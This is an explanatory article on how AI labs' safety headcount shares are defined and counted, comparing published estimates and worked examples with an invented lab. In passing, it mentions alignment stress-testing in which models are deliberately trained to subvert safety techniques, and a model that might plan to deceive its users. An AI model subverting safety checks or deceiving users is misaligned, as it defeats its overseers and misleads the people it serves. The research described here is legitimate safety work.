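# How AI labs count safety staff, and what the headcount share does and does not show

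## What counts as safety staff at an AI lab?

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Their staff includes people who work to make the models more capable and people who work to keep them from doing harm. Journalists often ask what percentage of a lab's employees work on making its models safe. That percentage is the lab's headcount share.

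In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people focused on AI safety could perhaps all fit on one transatlantic flight, though she acknowledged that this was a rough estimate. She found the gap between investment in their work and investment in more powerful systems disturbing. She was concerned about a technology that makes errors, has had little testing in real use and has harmed mental health.

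The share of staff who work on safety can be compared between labs only if everyone counts the same people, and no standard settles whom to count. People use the share as a test of a lab's priorities because so little else is visible from outside. Nobody outside a lab (and perhaps nobody inside it) can measure directly how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. Hiring also seems a fair check on whether executives mean what they say about safety, because it costs money and a lab that puts a researcher on safety has one fewer for capabilities research, meaning work to make models more able.

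As a starting definition, safety staff are employees who work to reduce harm from a lab's models. The labs' careers pages are a good public guide to this work. Job advertisements describe what a job involves and often name its department, but they don't show how many people already do it. Labs write them to attract applicants, so the list of duties is probably more reliable than the sentences about mission. Seven kinds of work arguably fit the definition.

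### The families of safety work

Alignment research tries to make models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job advertisement from the period of its Claude 4 models, lists seven topics for the team. One is "scalable oversight", which means keeping a model helpful and honest even where it is more capable than people. Another is stress-testing, in which researchers deliberately train a model to have a fault, such as a habit of subverting safety techniques, to study how the fault arises and how well their techniques hold up. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to find out why it behaves as it does, and Anthropic's list of open jobs, *Join our team*, has separate posts for them. Both kinds of researcher are trying to prevent a model from acting on aims its developers never intended. Anthropic emphasized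 powerful future systems, so when it wrote the advertisement, much of this work concerned harm that had not yet happened.

Model welfare, the study of whether models have interests that matter morally, is a borderline case even within this group of seven topics. It concerns harm to models, whereas the definition covers harm from them, but the same team works on it.

Other researchers test what a model could do if it, or someone using it, tried to cause harm. Heaton describes this work in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*. Staff work out how a model could cause catastrophic harm and which capabilities it would need. They design tests for those capabilities, run them at scale on current models, and try to predict when the missing capabilities will emerge. The results can directly affect release decisions. In *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)*, Anthropic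 advertised for engineers to build automated systems that test whether a new model is safe to release.

At OpenAI this work has belonged to a team called Preparedness. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* lists dangers including biological and cyber misuse, attack planning, loss of control over an AI system, and AI that improves itself. Somebody hired through OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* would build tests for such risks and also develop protections against them, so testing and fixing are partly the same job. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, but OpenAI denied it (TNW, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cyber.

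Safeguards staff, whom many technology companies call trust and safety, deal with the people who use a released model. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) advertises a job reviewing flagged accounts, deciding whether users have broken the company's rules, and acting against attempts to use Claude for cyberattacks or malware. Related openings at Anthropic cover fraud and scams, human exploitation, and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a specialist team that investigates real cases of misuse. The team works out who is behind the activity where the evidence allows, bans the accounts, uses what it learns to improve the automated filters, and shares findings with governments and the public. Because people are causing these harms now, the work is closer to fraud prevention at a bank than to research.

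Information security protects the lab's own systems. A lab's model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, are among the most sensitive things it owns. A thief with the weights could run the model without the lab's filters or account bans. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) describes an engineer who would design systems to protect weights, training data and customer data. This engineer could count as safety staff because a theft of the weights would undo much of the safeguards team's work. But a company with no interest in AI safety would still hire engineers to protect its trade secrets and customer data, which is a reason not to count them.

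"Policy" covers at least two jobs. Some policy staff write the rules for users. Anthropic's safeguards openings, for example, include a Policy Manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. Other policy staff deal with governments. Anthropic's *Join our team* lists a Manager, National Security Policy, and four regional leads for state and local affairs in the United States. Readers can't tell from these titles whether the people in the posts reduce harm by helping officials write good rules or mostly look after the company's commercial interests.

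Compliance staff make sure that a lab meets its legal duties and keeps its own promises. Their work often overlaps with security. For example, Anthropic advertised for a *Technical Program Manager, Security* to coordinate several teams so that the company meets the security commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of protections it has promised to put in place as its models grow more capable. The risk is that a lab trains or releases a model before the promised protections are ready.

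Staff in the remaining family train the product itself. They train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as for help making a weapon, while still answering harmless questions on similar subjects. They now do similar work on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. The job of OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* is to train models to take fewer harmful actions, partly by turning real failures into new training material. The concern is that an agent could do serious damage nobody asked for. OpenAI tells applicants that they need no safety experience and will work closely with the teams that build capabilities. Outsiders would find it hard to tell these staff apart from others who train models.

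The same difficulty arises with Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Honesty*, a job reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. A model that hallucinates less is safer for someone asking about medicine, but it is also a better product, so a lab would want it even without the safety benefit. People who want to measure what a lab does beyond its commercial interest will leave such work out, while those who want to measure its total effort against harm will include it.

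Departments do not match these families neatly either. The Frontier Red Team does technical research, but Anthropic places it within its Policy organisation, according to *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*. OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Preparedness* is a post on a safety team, but OpenAI files it under Data Science. On its own site, Anthropic files the alignment job under "AI Research & Engineering", the same label it gives to *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens*, a post for building large machine-learning systems. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* belongs to the safeguards team but works on testing models. Counting by department would miss some safety staff and include people who do other work, and published estimates differ partly for reasons like this.

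### Counting people and choosing a total

A headcount share is the number of safety staff divided by the total they are compared with. Both numbers depend on choices, starting with which unit to count.

A headcount counts each person once. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is a unit of working time, so two people who each spend half of a full-time week on safety make one FTE. The difference matters most for jobs that serve two purposes. For example, Anthropic has advertised for an engineer to lead work on the platform it uses to measure both the capabilities and the safety of its models. A headcount has to either include or exclude that engineer, while an FTE count can include only the share of their time spent on safety, if someone knows that share. A manager inside the lab could probably estimate it, but an outsider has to guess, and readers can't tell from the total that it includes a guess.

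Neither unit reflects seniority or pay. Anthropic offers $285,000 to $330,000 a year for the cyber enforcement analyst and up to $850,000 for the Frontier Red Team engineer, but the two jobs count equally in either unit.

The denominator is commonly all employees, technical staff (researchers and engineers of every kind) or research staff. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, of whom 900 are technical staff, and 400 of the technical staff do research. It has 80 safety staff: 50 researchers, 20 engineers and 10 people in non-technical policy jobs.

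| Denominator | Total | Safety staff within that total | Headcount share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |
| Technical staff | 900 | 70 | 7.8% |
| Research staff | 400 | 50 | 12.5% |

If the denominator includes only researchers, the numerator must also include only researchers. Dividing all 80 safety staff by the 400 researchers would give 20%, but that would not be the share of researchers who work on safety, because 30 of the 80 are not researchers.

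The total number of employees is usually the easiest to find, but it includes staff in every kind of job. Anthropic lists openings for alignment researchers alongside those for payroll specialists, data-centre electrical engineers and a salesperson for manufacturing customers in Tokyo. If the invented lab hired 500 salespeople, its safety share would fall from 4% to 3.2% even though its safety work hadn't changed.

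This total also includes different kinds of staff at different companies. Epoch AI, a research group that has analysed the labs' job postings, notes that Google's existing sales organisation distributes Gemini. A count of Google DeepMind's employees therefore probably omits many of the people who sell its models. If so, DeepMind would have a higher share of safety staff than a lab with its own sales force, even if the two had identical research teams.

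Research staff make a better denominator for judging whether safety research is keeping pace with capabilities research. But the number is hard to find, because labs define research staff differently and may not define them at all. At OpenAI, safety teams now report to a Vice President of Research and Safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, so a total for research there might or might not include them. Technical staff are a compromise, since that group leaves out sales and finance but still includes the engineers who write the Android app and the billing system.

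### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Whatever the denominator, a headcount share is an input measure, like money or computing power, and shows only what goes into safety work. Output measures track what the work produces, such as the number of misuse reports that Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team publishes. Outcome measures track what the work achieves. OpenAI's Agent Safety team, for example, builds metrics for the company's live products to find out whether the team's interventions work, and a fall in the rate of harmful actions by agents would be an outcome.

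Headcount share, output and outcome can change separately. If Anthropic hired ten more enforcement analysts, its safety headcount share would rise on the day they started. Their output, the accounts they reviewed, would come later. The outcome would be fewer successful cyberattacks carried out with Claude's help, which is difficult to establish because nobody can count the attacks that would have happened without the analysts.

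## How many people work on safety at the main labs?

Olson based her comparison with a transatlantic flight on a count of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short online summary of her March 2026 column, she found roughly 373 people working full-time on safety, out of more than 11,000 employees across the four labs, or about 3.4%.

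The denominator is the whole workforce, but it is less clear who the numerator includes. "Full-time" suggests that Olson left out people who split their time, such as an engineer who measures both the capabilities and the safety of models. Mentat criticizes the tally for not defining "safety" or disclosing the counting method. But Mentat also lists the column's figures as paywalled, so Olson may have explained more than the summary includes.

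Adding the four labs together also hides how much they differ. Mentat cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, without making clear whether these numbers are Olson's. If they are, subtracting them from the four-lab total leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Otherwise, that figure is unreliable, because the other source may have counted different people.

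A lab with almost no safety staff barely affects the combined share. If xAI had 1,000 of the 11,000 employees, the other three labs would have about 370 safety staff among 10,000 people, or 3.7%. Leaving xAI out would therefore raise the share by only 0.3 percentage points, from 3.4%. But applying the 3.4% average to xAI would give 34 safety staff there, more than ten times the reported number.

### Estimates from published research

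Six months before Olson's column, a researcher who tracks the growth of the AI safety field published much lower numbers. He listed 70 organisations that do technical safety research and 45 that do other safety work, such as governance and advocacy, and estimated the FTEs at each. His totals were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs in September 2025, up from his estimates of 300 and 100 in 2022.

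Only a few rows of his lists cover the labs. He listed 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 on a new safety team at Meta. He also listed 10 governance FTEs each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none at Anthropic. xAI is on neither list.

He found the organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, then estimated each one's headcount from its website. This works well for a small charity that lists all its staff online, but labs with thousands of employees usually don't. For those labs, he looked at their research agendas and output and estimated how many full-time people the work would need. He included teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, such as Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

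One reader was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few people and asked about the criteria. He replied that, as far as he knew, each had only a few teams of this kind, but that he could be underestimating them because both labs had been growing rapidly. He added that his approach could miss many staff who work on safety some of the time.

He concedes a good deal in that reply. His list gives the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, 50 technical FTEs, more than it gives any lab. Anthropic may have had a smaller technical safety effort than the institute, but his figure of 40 for the company looks low, given that it has separate teams for alignment, interpretability and red-teaming. He gave each organisation a single category, and Anthropic's is interpretability. If he was thinking mainly of that work, 40 is closer to the size of one research area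 than to the total for all of them.

He probably overcounted some other organisations. He listed 25 non-technical FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge. A researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to governing highly advanced AI, and he agreed that he might have overestimated. He also listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The total for the field could therefore be about right even if the figures for individual labs are badly wrong.

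Another critic objected that the researcher was counting people at organisations known for AI safety, rather than people who work on AI safety. That count omits people who do similar work elsewhere, such as in university departments that don't use the label, and includes staff at safety organisations who do something else. The critic expected the omissions to matter more, and the researcher agreed that he was using the number of people at these organisations as a proxy for the number who work on safety. Counts within a lab have the same problem, since some safety work happens in teams that nobody would call safety teams.

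His figures are also an unreliable measure of growth. His 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and his new count was 620. Faster hiring may explain some of the difference, but he had also revised his list of organisations, and a more complete list raises the total even without new hiring.

### What Anthropic has told investors

A lab's own records are the obvious source of a better number. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, contains the draft prospectus for the company's first public sale of shares. Investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus, so there is good reason to trust the basic facts in it.

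Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Neither that article nor Fried's *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which also covers the IPO filing, gives a number for safety staff, so their figures help establish only the total headcount, not the share who work on safety.

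Even so, growth this fast greatly affects the headcount share. A 3.4% share would be 32 people at 940 employees and 180 at 5,300. If Anthropic had started with 32 safety staff, it would have needed to add nearly 150 in 21 months to keep its share level. If it had added 100, its safety staff would have more than quadrupled while their share fell to 2.5%. Critics who reported a falling share and a company that reported a fast-growing team would then both be correct.

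OpenAI may be in a similar position. Mentat notes a report, published three days after Olson's column, that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce during 2026, which would cut its safety share by almost half if it hired no more safety staff.

Fast growth also makes it risky to combine numbers from different dates. Anthropic had an estimated 40 technical FTEs working on safety in September 2025. That is 4.3% of its workforce at the end of 2024, but 0.8% of its workforce in September 2026. If the company grew at a constant percentage rate between those dates, it had about 2,000 employees in September 2025, and the share was about 2%.

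Financial journalists have the same difficulty. Fried reports that Anthropic had revenue of $6.6 million per employee, slightly below Nvidia's $7.2 million. Anthropic's figure divides revenue from the previous 12 months by the latest headcount. Because the company was growing fast, a smaller workforce earned much of that revenue, so the figure understates revenue per employee over the year.

Some people with influence over safety are not employees. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and are meant to have expertise in fields including AI safety. The trust generally has the power to elect the directors who will make up a majority of the board. The trustees could affect Anthropic's safety decisions more than most of the company's researchers do, but a staff count would not include them.

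### How each kind of count goes wrong

Outsiders who want a safety headcount for one lab can check who wrote its papers, search professional profiles, ask people who have worked there, or rely on the company's own figure. Each method tends to miss different people.

Author lists are public and fairly easy to check, but they cover only people who publish. An analyst who bans accounts used for cyberattacks or an engineer who protects model weights may never write a paper. Papers can also appear long after the work, when some of the authors have changed jobs. Counting authors will usually underestimate a lab's total safety staff.

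A count of safety-paper authors can overstate or understate the number of safety researchers. The invented lab has 80 safety staff, of whom 50 are researchers. Suppose that 35 of the 50 published a safety paper last year, and that 20 colleagues from capabilities teams helped enough to become co-authors. Counting every author employed by the lab would give 55. That is close to the true number of 50, but it includes 20 capabilities researchers and omits 15 safety researchers. If the capabilities researchers then stopped helping, the count would drop to 35 even though the safety staff had not changed.

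The researcher who surveyed the field avoided part of this problem by estimating full-time equivalents (FTEs) instead of counting names. But authors rarely say how long they spent on a paper, so another careful researcher could reach a different estimate from the same papers.

Some lab staff who don't publish have profiles on professional sites such as LinkedIn. A researcher can search for everyone who names a lab as their employer and then look for words such as "alignment" or "safeguards". But many people at labs use the title "member of technical staff", which could belong to a safety researcher or to someone who makes models faster. A search for "safety" misses the safety researchers who list only that title. It may also pick up a salesperson who mentions an interest in AI safety, or someone who left the lab last year and hasn't updated their profile.

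If the total number of employees also comes from profiles, some of these errors may cancel out. For example, if a fifth of safety staff and a fifth of all employees have no profile, both counts will be a fifth too low and the share will be correct. But security staff and people who investigate criminals have more reason than most to keep their jobs private, so the share is probably still somewhat too low.

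Insiders such as team leaders know things that no public record contains, including who spends the week on safety, whatever their title, and who has moved to a product launch. But someone from an alignment team may count only alignment researchers and may know little about safeguards staff in another office. Insiders also tend to speak publicly when something has gone wrong, as they did after the 2024 departures from OpenAI, and people who left in protest may see the remaining effort differently from those who stayed. An insider's count is most useful when it comes with a date and a list of the teams included.

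A lab has payroll records, so it can count its employees better than anyone else, but it must decide which of them are safety staff and has an obvious reason to decide generously. A lab that wanted a high number could include everyone who trains its chatbot to make fewer false statements. That number might be accurate under the lab's definition but mislead readers who assumed it meant researchers trying to prevent a catastrophe. A list of teams with the number of people in each would be much more useful than a single total, because readers could leave out the teams they didn't think belonged.

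### Where the figures agree and conflict

The safety counts differ in date, method and coverage, and only Olson's comes with a denominator.

| Lab | Safety staff | Date | Who counts | Method | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together | About 373 | March 2026 | People working full-time on safety | Olson's tally, as summarised by Mentat | More than 11,000 employees (3.4%) |
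| OpenAI | About 200 | 2026 | Not defined | Reports cited by Mentat | None |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | 2026 | Not defined | Reports cited by Mentat | None |
| Anthropic | 40 FTEs | September 2025 | Technical safety research | Field survey, judged from research agendas and output | None |
| Google DeepMind | 30 FTEs, plus 10 in governance | September 2025 | Technical safety research and governance | Field survey, as above; governance figure partly a guess | None |
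| OpenAI | 15 FTEs, plus 10 in governance | September 2025 | Technical safety research and governance | Field survey, as above; governance figure partly a guess | None |
| Meta | 5 FTEs | September 2025 | Technical safety research | Field survey, as above | None |

The field survey counts 105 FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Olson's count for the same three labs, excluding the two or three people reported at xAI, is about 370. Hiring in the six months between the two counts could explain only part of the gap. Even if safety staff at all three labs had grown as fast as Anthropic's whole workforce did between the end of 2024 and September 2026, 105 would have become only about 170. Most of the remaining difference must come from differences in who was counted, or from mistakes.

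The figures also differ on which lab has the most safety staff. In the field survey, OpenAI has the fewest of the three. But if the 200 reported at OpenAI are part of Olson's 373, OpenAI has more than Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. This may be because OpenAI employs many people who deal with misuse of ChatGPT, whom the survey would have left out. Without a breakdown of the 200 by team, it is unclear whether OpenAI has a large research effort or a large enforcement operation.

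Safety staff are a small minority in all of the estimates. The survey's 105 FTEs would be about 1% of Olson's total of 11,000 employees, though the two figures are from different dates. Olson's estimate is 3.4%, and if she had missed half of the safety staff, the true share would still be below 7%. It would reach 10% only if she had missed more than 700 people. That would be surprising if she were looking only for researchers, but it is more plausible if "safety staff" also covers security, compliance and everyone who trains models to refuse harmful requests.

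## How much does the definition change the figure?

Larkfield is an invented AI lab with 5,000 employees, of whom 1,500 do research. Six of its groups do work that someone could reasonably call safety. The table shows the headcount share as each group is added, starting with those almost everyone would include.

| Group added | People | Running total | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | 90 | 90 | 1.8% |
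| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 60 | 150 | 3% |
| Safeguards | 250 | 400 | 8% |
| Security | 200 | 600 | 12% |
| Policy and compliance | 80 | 680 | 13.6% |
| Product training | 120 | 800 | 16% |

The widest count is almost nine times the narrowest for the same lab on the same day. Safeguards and security account for most of the difference, adding 5 and 4 percentage points, because they are the largest groups. When two published figures disagree, the first thing to check is whether each includes safeguards staff, who ban accounts, and security staff, who protect the computers.

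The product trainers spend only a quarter of their time teaching Larkfield's chatbot to refuse harmful requests. Leaving them out gives a safety share of 13.6%, and counting them all gives 16%. Counting them as full-time equivalents adds 30 staff instead of 120, for a total of 710, or 14.2%. An error in the one-quarter figure wouldn't matter much here, since even a true fraction of a half would give 14.8%.

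Changing the denominator has a larger effect. The 150 researchers in alignment, interpretability and dangerous-capability testing are 3% of Larkfield's employees but 10% of its research staff. Larkfield could truthfully announce that one in ten of its researchers works on safety, even though only 3% of its employees do safety research. The 10% is also higher than the 8% of all employees that results from including 250 safeguards staff, so a higher percentage doesn't always come from a wider definition.

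The definition can even change which of two labs looks better. Suppose that Denby, an invented rival of the same size, has 220 core researchers and 80 safeguards staff. Denby has the larger safety share if we count only core researchers (4.4% to 3%), but Larkfield does if we include safeguards staff (8% to 6%). Both rankings are correct under their own definitions. Larkfield may have more safeguards staff because it runs a popular chatbot that attracts a lot of misuse, while Denby sells mainly to businesses and has fewer accounts to police.

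### Growth in the rest of the company

Fast hiring in other roles would lower Larkfield's share, as it would Anthropic's. If Larkfield grows to 8,000 people and still has 150 core researchers, their share drops from 3% to 1.9%. To keep the share at 3%, Larkfield would have to hire another 90 core researchers.

How worrying this dilution is depends on what the 3,000 new people do. If they all sell the product or help customers, core researchers are still 10% of Larkfield's research staff. If 1,500 of them do capabilities research, that share falls to 5%, and the core researchers have many more new models and methods to test. Core researchers are 1.9% of all employees in both cases.

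More customers mean more accounts to review, so Larkfield would probably need more safeguards staff. Selling the model to another bank doesn't make an alignment researcher's problem harder, although a failure would then affect more people.

Job advertisements suggest that real labs have been hiring heavily outside research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed open roles at the leading labs for Epoch AI. In the year to early March 2026, sales and sales-related roles rose from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. By then they were the largest category at both companies, while research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

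Some of these new employees are engineers. Roles that help customers use AI rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI, with titles such as "AI Success Engineer" and "Forward Deployed Engineer". A lab might well count them as technical staff, in which case dividing by technical staff instead of all employees would remove only part of the dilution.

As Denain and Hutcheson point out, though, a team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. One advertisement could lead to one hire, ten or none. Counting advertisements could exaggerate the growth in sales hiring if a lab uses a single general advertisement to hire many researchers but posts a separate one for each sales job in each city. Research openings could also have grown in number while shrinking as a share. The study supports the claim that sales hiring has sped up relative to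 other hiring, but it can't show how far any lab's safety share has fallen, partly because it gives a single figure for research and no separate one for safety.

If OpenAI started with the roughly 200 safety staff that Mentat cites and added none, its reported hiring plan would reduce their share from 4.4% to 2.5%. *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* (Republic World, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that the Financial Times had learned from two people that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000. Reuters could not immediately confirm this. Most of the planned jobs were in product development, engineering, research and sales, so the new staff would probably include both salespeople and people who make models more capable.

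Outsourcing also affects the total. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings at xAI for human data work, in which people label or produce material for training models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind advertised no dedicated jobs for human labellers, and other labs tend to outsource such work or hire for it less visibly. If Larkfield moved 500 labellers from a contractor onto its own payroll, its share of core researchers would fall from 3% to 2.7%, even though the same people were doing the same work.

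### Training from human feedback

Most of the disputed jobs involve work that can make a chatbot both safer and easier to sell, such as work on hallucinations. The hardest kind to classify may be training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual arguments for treating such work as safety research. One argument is that a powerful system could do great damage by following an instruction too literally. Another is that what a model can do is different from how easily people can direct it towards a particular goal, and alignment researchers work on the second. A model might also keep its abilities in an unfamiliar situation but stop pursuing the goal its developers intended. Making it more capable would not fix that, so somebody has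 to work on the goal.

The main counterargument is that people prefer intelligent assistants, so a lab that trains a model to please them is partly training it to be more intelligent. In practice, many of these preferences concern business tasks such as completing code or summarising documents. People also want things that are bad for them or for others, so a model that satisfies their preferences could be addictive or help someone do harm.

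Ren and colleagues thought that arguments like these were an unreliable guide, so they measured how closely scores on safety tests followed general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills. They combined each model's results into one capabilities score, weighting the tests so that the scores differed as much as possible between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capabilities ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and the researchers treated anything under 40% as low.

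Two of the tests measured alignment with human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Scores there had a 62.1% correlation with the capabilities score. In MT-Bench, language models grade answers to 80 conversational questions by criteria meant to match human preferences, and the correlation was 78.7%. Ordinary capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the preference tests behaved much like two more capabilities tests. Scores on them also rose with the computing used in training, so a lab could probably improve its "alignment" results by training a bigger model.

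This is good evidence against counting everyone who trains a model to please its users. It is much weaker evidence against counting people who teach it to refuse requests for help with a weapon, because neither test was designed to measure such refusals. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and a correlation across many models doesn't show what any particular team achieved. At Larkfield, the finding supports counting the product trainers as 30 FTEs, for their work on refusals, rather than as all 120.

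*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) offers researchers a checklist that leads to a similar answer. One question is whether a project would advance general abilities, such as reasoning, planning, helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions. If it would, the project has a "capabilities externality", a side effect of making AI more capable. That is evidence, though not decisive, that the project doesn't improve the balance between safety and capabilities. Most of what Larkfield's product trainers do would have this side effect.

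An outsider who has only a job description will often struggle to apply this test. Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which safety tests would turn out to be unrelated to general ability, even though they could study the tests in detail.

### Security

Security is easier to separate from capabilities research. Ren and colleagues note that in ordinary computer systems, people can more easily tell security improvements from performance improvements. An engineer who makes Larkfield's model weights harder to steal doesn't make the model more capable. But Larkfield has a commercial reason to protect the weights anyway, which is an argument against counting this engineer as safety staff.

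A supporter of counting security staff can reply that a stolen model is equally dangerous whatever the lab's reasons for guarding it. The objection may also exclude more staff than its supporters want. Larkfield has commercial reasons to ban fraudsters and to stop its chatbot from embarrassing the company, so a strict rule against counting self-interested work would also remove many of the safeguards staff, and the share would drop back towards 3%.

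One compromise is to count only the security staff beyond those an ordinary software company of the same size would employ. If that company would have 120, Larkfield has 80 extra, and security adds 1.6 percentage points to the share instead of 4. But a fair comparison is hard to choose, because an AI lab has unusually valuable secrets, and even a purely selfish lab would probably hire more security staff than an ordinary software company.

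An FTE count would not depend on motives. It would include the hours that security staff spend protecting model weights and exclude those they spend on payroll records or customer databases. But one engineer may protect all three with the same system, such as better login controls, so any division of that engineer's week would be somewhat arbitrary.

### Interpretability that helps capabilities

Most people would count interpretability researchers as safety staff, though their work can also have commercial uses. Suppose a researcher at Larkfield traces the chatbot's arithmetic mistakes to one part of its network. The same method might someday reveal that a model is planning to deceive its users. Meanwhile, colleagues could use it to fix the arithmetic and sell a better product.

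Someone who favours a narrow definition could argue against counting this researcher by citing the checklist in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which lists reasoning and efficiency as general capabilities. The paper also argues that safety researchers don't need to advance capabilities to advance safety, because rapid progress in machine learning has already given them many avenues to pursue.

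The argument for counting the researcher as safety staff is that useful knowledge rarely has only one use. A method that gave no insight into why a model performs well or badly would probably not help much in finding dangerous behaviour either. Under the checklist, a capabilities side effect is something to weigh, so a project could have one and still do more for safety than for capabilities.

A headcount can classify people by the purpose of their work or by its effects. The lab knows the purpose when it hires someone, but outsiders have to trust the lab's description. Effects are closer to what people care about, but they may take years to appear, and the same researcher could move in and out of the count with each project. Purpose is the more practical basis, even though it includes some people whose work mostly ends up improving the product.

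Whether to count interpretability researchers matters far more to a narrow count than to a wide one. If 50 of Larkfield's 90 alignment and interpretability researchers specialise in interpretability, excluding them reduces the number of core researchers from 150 to 100, and their share of employees from 3% to 2%. Excluding the same 50 from the widest count reduces the share only from 16% to 15%. Security staff, by contrast, add 4 percentage points to a wide count and nothing to a count of researchers.

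### What a written rule would settle

Labs could settle many of these cases in advance by agreeing on a written rule. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) needed one to count AI safety research papers. It found no widely accepted standard, so it wrote its own definition. Analysts tested it by labeling papers and revised it over several rounds.

ETO's definition covers research on getting AI systems to do their intended job in real use with few harmful side effects. It usually includes alignment, explaining how AI systems work, resistance to malicious inputs, and monitoring. It excludes general improvements in accuracy or efficiency, most work on privacy, and the use of AI to detect cyber intrusions. ETO made the definition broad on purpose, and warns readers with a more specific interest, such as longer-term dangers, that its figures may not describe the research they have in mind.

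The rule is for papers, but an analyst could adapt it to jobs. At Larkfield, it would clearly include the alignment and interpretability researchers, and probably the staff who test for dangerous capabilities. It would include safeguards staff if the analyst treated their daily work as monitoring and control. It would exclude most security staff, because ETO counts only side effects that come directly from the actions of an AI system in use, and the theft of a model's weights is not one.

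Policy and compliance staff are harder to classify. ETO is less likely to include public policy research, because that research generally aims to change other people's incentives rather than to make systems safer directly. But ETO does include training for AI developers and some other governance measures, so a few of Larkfield's compliance staff might qualify. The product trainers would not, since ETO requires safety to be a paper's main subject and the trainers spend most of their time on other things. Leaving out both groups gives 400 people, or 8%.

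ETO also excludes any paper whose subject or argument is unclear. A similar rule for jobs would make a lab's figure more conservative and give the lab a reason to describe its teams clearly. It would not make 8% the correct figure, and someone worried about stolen weights could still prefer 12%, but they could compare Larkfield with another lab that had followed the same rule.

### Who gains from a wide or narrow definition

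A lab that wants to look responsible will usually prefer a wide definition. Larkfield would make a better impression on regulators, customers and job applicants who care about safety if it reported 800 safety staff instead of 150. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting work that mainly improves capabilities as safety research. Counting every product trainer as safety staff would come close to that. At the extreme, a lab that calls safety everyone's job could report a share of 100%.

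Some people outside the labs also have reason to want a wide definition. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that research at leading AI companies was increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-deployment testing. Someone who shares their concern with safety and reliability in everyday use could fairly object to counting only Larkfield's 150 core researchers, because that omits the staff who deal with harm after release.

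Critics who think labs neglect safety benefit from a narrow definition. Olson compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error, which is much easier to defend at 3% than at 16%. Safety charities have a similar incentive, since a field with few workers looks more in need of donations. A narrow count can still be valid, because people who fear losing control of a powerful model have good reason to ask how many people work on that problem, and most fraud investigators don't work on it.

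The disagreement is partly about which dangers are real. In 2024, a former OpenAI employee told Fortune that the company was increasingly marginalising people who focused mainly on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The same article reported that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, three prominent AI researchers, considered the safety community's focus on AI as a threat to humanity overhyped. A fall in the number of AGI safety researchers would alarm the former employee, but someone who agreed with Ng, Li and LeCun might see it as a sensible use of staff.

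The narrowest definition gives every lab a share of zero. In the discussion of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, one commenter argued that none of these companies does any safety work that could prevent a catastrophe. Another said many labs still publish commercially useful safety work. The first commenter may be right that the work would fail, but a count that excludes all work unlikely to succeed can't show whether a lab has doubled its safety effort or abandoned it.

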